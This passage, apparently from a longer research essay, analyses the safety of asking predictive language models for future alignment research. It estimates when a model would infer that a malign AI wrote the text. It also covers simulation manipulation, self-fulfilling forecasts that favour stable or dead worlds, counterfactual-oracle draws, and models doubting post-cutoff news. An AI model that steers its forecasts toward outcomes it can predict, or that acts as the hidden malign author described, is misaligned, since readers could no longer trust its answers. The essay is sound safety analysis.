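Both p and h in the formula are the model's probabilities, since the model produces the text. Suppose we think a malign AI has a one in a million chance of existing, and that a particular discovery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing next year through human work. If such an AI would certainly publish the discovery, we would expect an honest answer 99.9% of the time. But if the model gives the AI a 1 in 100 chance and human discovery a 1 in 100,000 chance, the odds of a malign author are about 1,000 to 1.

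The model's p may be high if it has too little information to determine what other AI laboratories have built, and more information could lower its h. For example, detailed information about alignment research might show that no current project is close to a solution, even if the person writing the prompt is more hopeful.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor should always give some weight to the possibility that a malign AI wrote the text, even if the training data contains no examples of such an AI. A request for work beyond normal human ability increases that weight, so they expect models to predict the writing of malign superintelligent AIs before any such AI exists.

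### Feeding predicted research back in

People who need more than five years of research might feed a prediction back into the model as if it were work that exists today, then ask for another five years of research. Research that seems to appear overnight is improbable, and each round makes the scenario more improbable.

Suppose five years of research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing overnight without a malign AI, perhaps because a secret project published everything at once. Suppose also that p, the prior probability of a malign AI, is 1 in 10,000, and that such an AI would certainly produce the text. Feeding the research back in once then raises the probability of a malign AI to about 9%. If people feed research back in again to get a third set of five years, and the second sudden advance is as unlikely as the first, the chance of both advances happening without a malign AI is one in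 a million, and the probability of a malign AI rises to 99%.

The two advances may not be independent. If the secret project had a 1 in 10 chance of publishing a second advance after the first, the probability of a malign AI would fall from 99% to 50%, which is still far too high. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists chaining predictions safely as an open problem.

The improbability stops growing once the model infers that a predictor like itself wrote the research. But Hubinger and colleagues note that if a model infers it is predicting its own output, almost anything it writes counts as a correct prediction. This makes the model's behavior very hard to predict.

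### A simulated world

In the table of explanations, a simulation received less than 1% of the probability, but only because of the number chosen for it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor might give much more weight to the possibility that its training data came from a simulation, and then predict that the people or AIs running the simulation suddenly alter events. A future malign AI could even run many simulations of the predictor to influence its output.

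Unlikely conditions could also lead a model to suspect that it is in a simulation. A lucky result from a random number generator is suspicious because someone running a simulation might arrange it. The probability the model gives to being in a simulation therefore sets another floor on how unlikely a condition can be before the model explains it this way. People can lower the floor set by malign AI by asking about a time when such an AI was less likely to exist, but this doesn't help with a simulation, which could contain any period.

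Hubinger and colleagues think the answer depends on how the model represents its camera. If the model predicts only what a particular physical process of collecting web pages will record, a simulated copy of that process is irrelevant. If it considers every process that could have produced its data, it will also consider simulations. The model might never represent simulations, since they don't help it predict ordinary text, but a very general search for explanations would include them anyway. The researchers doubt that prompts can fix this and think people would need tools for understanding the model's internals.

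An earlier theoretical version of this worry concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of predicting data. The method uses every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that some of these programs would simulate other universes, whose inhabitants might simulate ours. If those inhabitants wanted us to act in a certain way, they would have an incentive to alter their simulation to change our predictions.

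The commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* who feared that a hidden AI was a more likely explanation than Jermyn's religion cited this argument. Jermyn replied that a language model gets its probabilities from data about the real world. That seems right as far as this prior goes, since there is no obvious reason why training on web pages would give a model the Solomonoff prior.

But the commenter had another argument that doesn't depend on it. If the world as we know it is very unlikely to lead to a certain future, most of that future's probability may come from a different past, such as one in which an AI has already taken over. The same reasoning produces the floor, and it works with any prior that gives such a past enough weight. The commenter therefore wanted to ask only for worlds that are fairly probable given today's world. Jermyn asked why a hidden AI should be more likely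 than people doing something weird. That is the right question to ask about each condition, but answering it requires estimates of p, s and h, which neither Jermyn nor the commenter offered.

### Worlds where research is further along

People might also have been able to do more than the argument assumes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model might explain unusually good research by inferring that the whole field is further along. If such a world is reasonably probable, it sets a lower limit on the probability of the research, and the model is less likely to infer a stranger explanation.

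Suppose the field as we know it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a solution next year. Suppose the model also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the field started decades earlier, in which case it would have a 1 in 10 chance of producing a solution next year. The chance that humans write a solution next year is then about 1 in 10,000. With the earlier figures for the malign AI, the odds that it wrote the solution, rather than humans, fall from 100 to 1 to about even.

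This reply leaves the formula intact, since h should include every way humans could have produced the text. It is most convincing when the model's training data contains little about the field, or when the prompt describes a different history. If the training data includes last month's research, that is strong evidence against the field being decades ahead, unless the advanced work was secret. If alignment research is further along, AI may be too, which would raise p as well as h. An earlier start to alignment research helps only if people took longer to build capable AI.

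### Whether real models reason this way

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI". In the one sample they report, it wrote a bland article about job losses and possible misuse, ending with a statement that an AI writer had written it. When they instead asked for the author right after the title, the model answered "Sophia".

They suggest that the model may have taken its own text as a sign of an AI author. It may also have learned that people rarely end an article by stating who wrote it this way, but AI-written articles sometimes do. The other answer, Sophia, is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so it may not have meant a human either. The model had been further trained to follow instructions, which might have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The same prompt later produced different text, and the article was quite ordinary. The sample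 shows that a model can name an AI as the author, but not that better writing makes it more likely to do so.

A cleaner test would be to give a base model the moves and date of a chess game and measure how much probability it assigns to human and computer names for the players. If strong play raised the probability of computer names for games dated 2022 but not for games dated 1990, the model would be using both quality and date to infer who played. But it could have learned to do this from many games labelled with the players' names. It has no comparable collection of alignment papers by malign AIs posing as humans, so it would have to generalize to a kind of author absent from its training data.

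Training may also do little to correct the probabilities that the floor depends on. Suppose that one document in 10,000 has some unusual kind of author, but a model estimates one in 10 million. If the model's predictions are otherwise perfect, this error raises its average loss by less than a thousandth of a bit per document, even when the author's identity is obvious from the text. Yet the error changes the floor by a factor of 1,000. If the model instead overestimated the probability of a malign AI author, a malign AI would become the leading explanation for much less remarkable requests.

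## How far ahead to ask

The probability that a malign AI wrote a text depends on both the text's date and how remarkable it is. Such an AI would have little time to appear before a post dated next year, but 24 years before one dated 2050.

Let h be the yearly rate at which malign AI comes to write or steer research text. If the rate stays constant, and people never regain control of the writing once they lose it, then the probability that they have lost it after t years is

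P(malign AI by year t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

because exp(−ht) is the chance of getting through t years without it happening. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates. In the last column, the rate starts at 1% a year and rises by two percentage points each year, as it might if AI systems kept getting more capable.

| Years ahead | 2% a year | 10% a year | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 2% |
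| 5 | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 63% | 67% |
| 24 | 38% | 91% | 99.8% |

The rising rate matches the constant 2% rate after one year, but by year ten it is worse than the constant 10% rate. So we can infer little about the risk in ten years from even a good estimate of next year's risk.

The formula is crude because it treats research text as either all safe or all malign. A malign AI might write on some websites and ignore others, and a small forum whose members know each other might stay human-written for longer than the rest of the web.

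### When a longer horizon helps

For an ordinary post, a shorter horizon is safer. If there is a 1% chance that malign AI will have taken over the writing within one year and a 30% chance within ten, those are also the chances that it wrote the post. This is because people would otherwise have written something similar at either date.

A breakthrough is different because people need time to make one. Suppose they have a 0.01% chance of producing it by themselves within one year and a 5% chance within ten, and that a malign AI would certainly publish it. The odds of a malign author are then

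one year: 1% / 0.01% = 100 to 1

ten years: 30% / 5% = 6 to 1

The longer horizon lowers the probability that a malign AI is the author from 99% to 86%. This improves the odds about seventeenfold, but a malign AI is still by far the more likely author.

Asking further ahead helps only if the human chance grows by a larger factor than the AI's. Here the human chance grows 500-fold and the AI's grows 30-fold. But if people have a 10% chance of reaching a result within a year, their chance can grow at most 10-fold, so for that result asking one year ahead is safer than asking ten years ahead.

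The same figures limit how much waiting can help. In 30% of futures a malign AI is writing by year ten, so the risk at that date is at least 30% for any request. People's chance of producing the result by then is at most 70%, so it can grow more than 30-fold only if it started below about 2.3%. A result that unlikely already had at least a 30% chance of a malign author at one year. With these numbers, a longer horizon can reduce the risk only for requests that were already bad, and it can't make them safe.

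Asking for a later date can help more if malign AI is rarer. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, the odds of a malign author for the same breakthrough are 10 to 1 after one year but about 1 to 5 after ten. Someone who thought malign AI was this unlikely would have good reason to ask for the later date, though a one in six risk is still too high if reading a single malign answer could be fatal.

Hubinger and colleagues note that the further ahead a model predicts, the less improbable a result has to be before a deceptive AI becomes the model's likelier explanation for it. If the chance of such an AI appearing is 2% a year, it is as likely an explanation as human effort for a result that people have a 2% chance of reaching within one year, or an 18% chance of reaching within ten. Moving a request from next year to 2036 therefore makes the problem worse unless people are much more likely to reach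 the result by then.

### How much of the near future people will write

The proposals of 2022 and 2023 treated the next few years as a period when humans would still write most text. Hubinger and colleagues thought that articles written only by humans, even unusual ones, were probably fairly safe for a model to predict, and that AI-written articles were not. Since then, AI-written text has become common.

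In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. They combined two AI-text detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

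The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure from the same archive. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Much of the gap is probably because Pew used one detector and reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for AI text that the detector missed. Pew's restriction to English can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

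Both figures include old pages, whereas a request about next year is for new text. Pew found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University put the share at about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The firm Graphite found a higher share among new English-language articles, but that share has stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI systems mainly wrote 48% of these articles within two years of ChatGPT's release, and about half since early 2025.

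AI's share of the whole web can grow quickly even as its share of new articles levels off, because new pages are added to old ones that people wrote. But the levelling-off makes a straight-line forecast doubtful. Another five years at 8.1 points a year would take the whole web to about 64%, which is hard to reach if only half of new text comes from AI. The two studies count different things, though, because Graphite left out pages that an AI had only edited.

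For research papers, the estimates depend heavily on what one counts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They used 379 words that became more common after chatbots spread, such as "delves", and projected from 2018–2022 how often human authors would have used them otherwise. The word "these", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the share of assisted abstracts would have to be at least

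(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

Larger sets of words give tighter bounds. By this method, 89% of full papers from December 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing or editing somewhere in the text. In random passages of 255 words, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The projection becomes less reliable with time, because people may pick up chatbots' vocabulary or start avoiding it. The results roughly agree with surveys in which scientists report their own use of AI.

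AI wrote far fewer papers than it helped to edit. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated the share of computer science preprints that were AI-generated, mostly from titles and abstracts. For 2025, their two methods gave 19% and 23% for ordinary research papers, and 28% and 43% for review papers, which included surveys and position papers. Much writing about alignment is discussion rather than experiment, so the review-paper figures may be closer to the share a model should predict there.

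Rules against AI writing haven't kept it out either. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, required submissions to its position paper track to be substantially human-written. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the track rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, because a detector flagged too many of their passages as AI-generated. The detector would be unlikely to flag most passages by mistake in a paper that an AI had only polished, unless its mistakes tend to cluster within a paper.

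### AI authors and malign authors

None of these studies measured malign authorship. A researcher who has a chatbot correct her English still decides what the paper claims, and a company that generates a thousand product pages is using an AI for the company's own ends. For text that an AI writes directly,

P(malign author) = P(AI author) × P(malign | AI author)

The measurements cover only the first factor. If the AI-written share of new text rises from 1% to 50%, and one AI author in a million is malign at both times, the chance that a malign AI wrote a given text rises fiftyfold, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 million, which is still negligible for an ordinary post. The product also leaves out malign AIs that persuade people to write for them, so a low share of AI text doesn't prove that the rest is safe.

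Harmless AI authors are also a new innocent explanation for remarkable work. In the breakthrough example, people had a 0.01% chance of producing it within a year. If ordinary AI assistants make them ten times as likely to succeed, the odds of a malign author fall from 100:1 to 10:1. But the same progress could make malign AI more likely too, and if it raises that chance from 1% to 10%, the odds return to 100:1. The spread of AI therefore lowers the risk only if it speeds up honest research more than the arrival of malign AI.

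People can clearly no longer just ask for text from next year and expect a human to have written it. They could still make a human author more likely by choosing where the text appears. Pew found signs of AI authorship on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, a tenth of the rate on .com pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the few hundred websites most central to the web's network of links, and 27.5% for the least central, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Asking for a page on a university's website is thus more likely to return human writing than leaving the source open. Choosing the website offers less protection against malign AI, which could prefer the sites that readers trust.

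### Timelines as an input

A model's estimate of when malign AI might appear has to come from its training data, which contain many conflicting forecasts, some made long before the systems of 2026 existed.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In its next update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. Lucassen and Hubinger's illustrative forecast in 2022 put the arrival of AI that makes alignment urgent 25 years away, but that is a different and probably later event than Automated Coder.

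An automated programmer need not be malign, but the danger could start to grow faster once one arrives. Suppose the chance that malign AI takes over research text is 1% a year before then and 10% a year afterward. The total chance then depends on both how far ahead we ask and when the automated programmer arrives.

| Milestone arrives in | One year ahead | Five years ahead | 24 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
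| 1.5 years | 1% | 31% | 90% |
| 3 years | 1% | 21% | 88% |
| 25 years | 1% | 5% | 21% |

The first two rows roughly match Kokotajlo's newer and older medians, counted from late 2026. The risk at one year is the same whichever forecast the model has adopted, but at five years it varies by a factor of six. This is a good reason to ask about short horizons even if short timelines are wrong, because the person asking needs to know much less about the model's forecast.

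The one-year column would change if the milestone had already passed, or if the model's predictions assumed it had. The risk one year ahead would then be about 10%, because the 10% rate would apply from the start. If the model's estimate of today's date is wrong, its prediction may also cover a longer period than the person asking intends.

A model's forecasts may also be out of date. A model whose training data end in 2025 can't have learned that Kokotajlo moved his median in 2026, so it might predict a safer 2031 than a better-informed model would. This protects the reader in a narrow sense, because the model would be less likely to predict a malign author. But it would also describe a future that people no longer expect, and its account of researchers' work in that future would be less useful.

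### Forecasts that change what they describe

Longer horizons also give people more time to act on what the model predicts. If the model predicts that the Alignment Forum of 2031 will favour a certain research plan, a laboratory that reads this may adopt the plan now, and others may follow. The forecast could then come true whether or not the plan was good.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a model that predicts share prices. Traders read its forecast that the market will fall, so they sell, and the market falls. They would have preferred a rise, but anyone who expects a fall does better by selling. A forecast that remains correct after people react to it is called a fixed point, and there can be more than one.

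A model's forecast of a market crash could help cause one. If the model announces a 20% chance, few people might sell, and the chance would really be 20%. If it announces 90%, many might sell, and the chance would really be 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty about the outcome, so its expected error is smaller, at about 0.47 bits compared with 0.72. A model that chose between them by expected error would announce the 90% chance, simply because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

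This can happen without any long-term plan. The model only has to account for its own influence and choose the most accurate answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model would favour very stable worlds, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers would presumably refuse to bring about a future that looked terrible. The remaining risk is predictable futures that look good but aren't, and people are worse at judging the distant future than next month.

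It is uncertain whether real models reason this way. Hubinger and colleagues say that training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises it, because the model's own predictions never affected the text it learned from. The data do include people reasoning about forecasts that change events, so a model could learn the idea from them. A fixed point is also hard to compute, and a model might stop after a step or two, or just guess other predictors' forecasts. In 2026, models are less separate from their training data than they were, since much new text comes from earlier language models. A new model's data can include what its predecessors wrote and how people responded.

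### Leaving the answer unread

People might prevent this by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. If they told the model only that they had ignored their predictor, it could assign a higher probability to a malign AI being involved, so Hubinger and colleagues prefer to specify that the answer went unread because of a random draw.

Before drawing a random number, people commit to discarding the model's answer unread if a certain number comes up. They then ask the model about the world in which that number came up. Because the commitment is real, the predicted world differs from theirs only in the result of the draw. The answers they do read describe what would have happened if they hadn't read them. This is close to the counterfactual oracle, an older proposal for AI systems that only answer questions.

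A malign AI could have tampered with the generator, so the danger depends on how rare the chosen number is. For example, the model might assign a 1 in 10,000 probability to there being a malign AI that would always force the number to come up.

| Chance of discarding the answer | Chance of a malign AI, given that the number came up |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

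A common draw is therefore much safer than a rare one, but people have to throw away more answers. Discarding one in ten seems acceptable. A common draw also avoids another problem that Hubinger and colleagues raise, which is that people in the predicted world might see a very unlikely number, conclude that they are living in a simulation, and start behaving strangely.

Long horizons make the method harder to use. One question about next month is much easier to isolate than a forecast for five years, during which people would consult the model many times and any answer might change their research. If each of ten answers had a separate draw with a one in two chance of being discarded, all ten would go unread only once in 1,024 times. A single draw could cover the whole period, but the laboratory would then have to accept an even chance of not using its model for five years.

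Even a perfectly random draw doesn't stop other models from predicting the discarded answer. Models trained in similar ways may also give similar answers without predicting each other, so discarding one answer changes little if people read nineteen others like it. This is why Hubinger and colleagues wanted the predicted world to contain no powerful AI.

That requirement is stricter than avoiding malign AI, and a short horizon no longer helps to meet it, because powerful AI systems, including many that make predictions, will almost certainly exist next year. To meet it in full, users have to ask about an altered world or a time before such systems existed. If they ask about next month instead, they accept that other models will influence the answer and rely on that influence having little time to do harm.

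## Whether models predict later text or treat it as fiction

Asking a model for text from a future date, whether next month or 2050, is useful only if the model forecasts what people will write then. The model might instead produce what someone today would write under that date, such as a short story, a parody or an essay of predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this simulating a counterfactual present, because the page would be written today and given a later date.

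Training seems to favour treating later text as fiction, because every page dated 2050 in the training data was written by a present-day author. But most dates in the data are accurate, and a model could extend this rule beyond the cutoff. An article dated 3 May 2019, for example, was nearly always written that day. The data contain no pages actually written after the cutoff, so they can't settle which rule holds there.

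Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might extend the rule because its training data come from many years, so it could easily predict that the collection also includes later ones. Developers might also train a model on text up to 2021 and then on text from 2022. The model's uncertainty about when the collection stopped matters much more for near dates than for distant ones.

Suppose a model's data end in mid-2025, with one page in a million falsely dated March 2026 and one in a million falsely dated March 2050. If the collection had continued past either month, one page in 1,000 would genuinely come from that month. If the model assigns a 1% chance to the collection having continued past March 2026, a page with that date is about ten times as likely to be genuine as false. If it assigns a one in a million chance to the collection having continued past March 2050, a page with that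 date is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as genuine. The short horizons that people prefer for safety would then be the most likely to get real forecasts. However, training does little to maintain that 1% estimate, since no genuine page from March 2026 ever appears in the data.

### What fiction can teach a model

Some people expect the fiction in the training data to help with prompts about counterfactual worlds. A commenter on Wentworth's post about human mimicry disputed his claim that nobody can query a counterfactual world just by prompting. The commenter pointed out that plenty of fiction is set in other worlds, and that old or mistaken texts don't describe the current real one either. So people could ask for a post by a researcher who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment.

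Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all of that fiction. He wants to ask a model for the text that someone in a safer world would really write in 2050, because nobody here knows what it would contain. A model can learn from fiction only how people here imagine that text.

The commenter then said that a model given a prompt announcing a post from a researcher in 2050 could treat it as the start of a story and follow the conventions of fiction, or treat it as a factual post and extend current trends. Nobody can set the interpretation directly, but the commenter thought that enough prompting would come close to doing so.

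Wentworth partly agreed. Forum posts in the training data span a fairly broad range of dates, so a model could plausibly learn how they change over time and extrapolate. But he argued that if AI is going to take over our world, the data contain no posts from a world where it isn't, so a model couldn't learn how people there write. He allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but anyone who could write that program wouldn't need the language model.

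The two cases seem closer than Wentworth suggests, since the training data contain no posts from 2050 either. A model that can extend a trend through time might also extend what it has learned about how researchers work when they have more time and less pressure. But both are extrapolations, whereas the training data contain many stories, so fiction is the safer prediction if a prompt looks at all like the opening of a story.

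### Early tests on GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present rather than the future date in the prompt, even when explicitly told not to.

They also asked text-davinci-002, one of the GPT-3.5 models, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even if nothing obvious in the text indicated the year. But the pattern was irregular. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed plain cues, accepting an article about snow in New York dated July and one about the Democrats' success in the midterms dated to years without midterm elections.

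This is weak evidence. A model that accepts snow in July is not very sensitive to whether a date fits a text, so its answers about later dates may reflect little more than the unfamiliarity of the number. It might also label an article inauthentic and still continue it with a serious forecast. Hubinger and colleagues themselves only weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

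An earlier version of their trial with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" was more encouraging. It added a future date to the prompt where the published version adds "ARC Technical Report". They removed that example after investigating the effect of future dates further, because they were no longer convinced that it was real.

### True news that looks false

Many current assistants can read web pages from after their training cutoff, so people can now observe how a model treats text that really comes from its future. The best-known case is Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried it a day early. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the model kept replying that the year was still 2024, when its training data ended. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of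 Google searches, and its replies described them as fake. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that a Google search eventually corrected the error.

The problem continued after the launch. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post with examples from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before its answers. When asked who leads the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the 2026 news pages as alternate reality or satire. It treated search results about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* as simulated and concluded that someone was testing it. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it assumed that the user wanted a forecast written as current news.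 The author says the model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes sharing a picture from a security camera, which the model said showed the wrong year. The user played along and eventually convinced the model that it was in April 2024 and receiving information from someone in 2025. Another user reported that the same model gave the right date on the Gemini website, where it has search and other tools.

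In January 2026, an editor at the magazine WIRED asked several assistants about the United States' capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's model did not. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) says that such tools can in theory handle breaking news but may not be optimised for it. ChatGPT's denial may therefore show only how a model answers without searching the web.

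A model that rejects surprising reports will often be right. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a system that judged a video about an asteroid striking the moon. The system searched for reports because such an event would be global news, found none, and correctly called the video fake. But a model that judged videos by their content alone called a video of a real construction accident fake, on the grounds that the injury was highly improbable. Models seem to get worse at checking claims about events after their training cutoff. In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on later ones. That drop doesn't show whether the model mostly rejected true claims or accepted false ones.

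These assistants have also had training that base models lack. A commenter on the February post suspected that Gemini's distrust was a side effect of training it to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants text to take control of a model, often by making odd claims about its situation. A base model might be much more likely to treat a 2026 news page as real.

Gemini treated the 2026 news as hypothetical and still worked out a sensible answer from it, so this would not necessarily spoil a forecast. A model can treat the year 2050 as hypothetical and still be useful to someone asking about it, as long as it works out what people would write then instead of following the usual course of stories set in 2050.

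### Evidence from inside models

Researchers have found several distinctions inside models that could help with this. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) studied whether models internally separate probable, improbable and impossible events, and found that their representations reflect human judgements of plausibility. Models may also distinguish future dates from past ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that OLMo2-7B, a fairly small model, coherently separates past and future years in its choice of verb tense.

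A model's internal activity can show when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes training a model on a series of datasets, one after another. Probes could then tell with over 90% accuracy whether a name came from the earliest or the latest dataset, including names not used to train the probes. But the order of training is chronological only if developers arrange the data that way, and it doesn't include events after the cutoff.

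*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined how a model internally represented the truth of statements before and after various conversations. These representations hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name became conscious, but still much less than after conversations in which the model itself had played a role. The researchers tried only two stories. If the pattern holds more widely, a model can write a convincing story about 2050 without changing its internal representation of what is true, so fluent writing about 2050 is little evidence that the model is forecasting. Asking the model to play a researcher in 2050 might change that representation more than asking for a story about one.

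Training a model to accept surprising claims can make it worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by having models complete a sentence stating whether something was real or fictional. They used real names, famous fictional names such as Hogwarts, and invented names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single false fact did worse at this task after training. The model trained to accept facts placed between markers in its prompt kept most of its ability.

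### When the text looks like a prompt

A page dated 2050 appears in a model's input because somebody typed it into a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to assign some probability to this explanation, especially for very unlikely observations, because its training data probably include prompts paired with the outputs of predictive models. The model might then predict what the person would have typed next, so that a request for a paper produces only a longer request. Even a model that strictly predicts web pages might predict that the most probable source of the text is an online database of prompts.

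One remedy is to make prompts that the model can't distinguish from real documents. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell the two apart and using only the prompts it classifies as real. They doubt this would work, because many things are easier to check than to produce. For example, nobody is known to have factored the number RSA-2048. A genuine page from 2050 might give its factors, and anyone could check them by multiplying, but a person writing a prompt today can't supply them. The writer could leave out all such details and let the model fill them in, but the omissions might themselves reveal that the text is a prompt.

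Made-up video has a similar weakness. If a scene subtly breaks the laws of physics, the model may treat it as part of an animated film. Another AI could produce a more consistent scene, but the model might then identify it as AI-generated and start predicting that AI's output. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a second model's report about the scene, for example that it contains a dog, instead of on the video itself.

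Under the other remedy, the model still recognises a prompt, but it predicts what its camera would show if the observation were real, rather than what the person would type next. Hubinger and colleagues think a model could quite plausibly learn this, but they are uncertain. They expected AI companies to have to solve the problem anyway, because a model that only extends its prompts is of little use. Assistants now answer questions instead of adding more of them, but this doesn't show that they treat what a prompt reports as real.

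Sutradhar and Roger provide more direct evidence, using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. In the original Qwen3-8B, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, a false fact between the markers registered much like a true one. So training can change how a model treats the contents of a prompt, but it worked less well for events after the cutoff, which are the ones that matter for requests about the future.

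### How much corroboration helps

People can rule out jokes and fiction by adding observations to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit both a serious prompt and an April Fools' post. To rule out the joke, they would add that the book stayed online for several days, that it didn't appear on 1 April, that specialists analysed it in detail and that reliable newspapers covered it. They also suggest adding endorsements that alignment researchers have signed cryptographically. They expect such additions to make the problem minor in the long run.

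Each observation makes a joke less likely, but the person writing the prompt can add as many as she wants. Suppose a model initially assigns a joke 1,000 times the probability of a real textbook, and a prompt a hundredth of the probability of a real textbook. Suppose also that each added observation is ten times as likely if the textbook is real as if it is a joke, and twice as likely in a prompt as in reality, because real events seldom leave such a convenient record.

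| Added observations | Real textbook | Joke | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 9% | 91% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| 6 | 61% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 9% | under 0.01% | 91% |

With these numbers, four observations are best, and each additional one makes the model more likely to treat the text as fiction. The best number in practice depends on how natural the observations look, which nobody has measured for requests about 2050.

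Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3 went similarly. He kept adding articles and images, but they all came from him, and the model was already treating his claims as unreliable. Letting the model search the web worked better, presumably because he couldn't have forged the results. Search isn't a reliable fix, though, since it can't return pages from 2050, and a few months later Gemini treated even its own search results as simulated.

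Cryptographic signatures are also hard to forge, because only someone with a researcher's private key can produce her signature. But the researcher would have to sign an endorsement of a textbook that doesn't exist. If researchers made a habit of this, a well-informed model would learn to ignore their signatures.

People would probably have a language model write many of the supporting documents. Slocum and colleagues found that a Llama model rated their invented documents on most subjects as highly synthetic. Revising the documents several times made little difference, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised ones as more synthetic. Yet the Llama model adopted the documents' claims when trained on them. A model in training has to predict the documents whether or not they look forged, but when they appear in a prompt, signs of forgery make it more likely that the text that follows is also made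 up.

### Labels for date and source

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest marking every training document with its true date and web address. A story set in 2050 but published in 2021 would be labelled 2021, so the model could learn to distinguish the date in a text from its publication date. The model would never have seen a page labelled 2050, whether fictional or genuine, so training would no longer give it a reason to treat such a page as fiction, but it would still have to extrapolate from earlier years. The address would help to exclude a parody on another website.

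They would insert these labels at random points in the text, an idea they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. This would also let people measure how a model interprets a text. Someone could type a post dated 2050, add the marker that opens a label, and see which dates and addresses the model assigns high probability to. If those were 2024 and the address of a fiction site, the model would be treating the post as fiction.

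Errors in the date labels could stop a model from predicting later text. Suppose the software that collects pages misreads 2005 as 2050 once in ten million pages. If the model assigns an even lower probability to a page really being from 2050, it will respond to that label with text from 2005. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to keeping training labels as genuine as they can, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. People could still use a false label in a prompt, as long as the model has learned to predict only its training data. A model that predicts any text resembling its training data might learn that labels in prompts are often false.

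Sutradhar and Roger added documents about true facts because, if their markers had enclosed only false facts, the model could have learned that any marked text was false. Similarly, a model taught about future labels using invented pages might learn that a future label means an invented page.

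## What date models think it is

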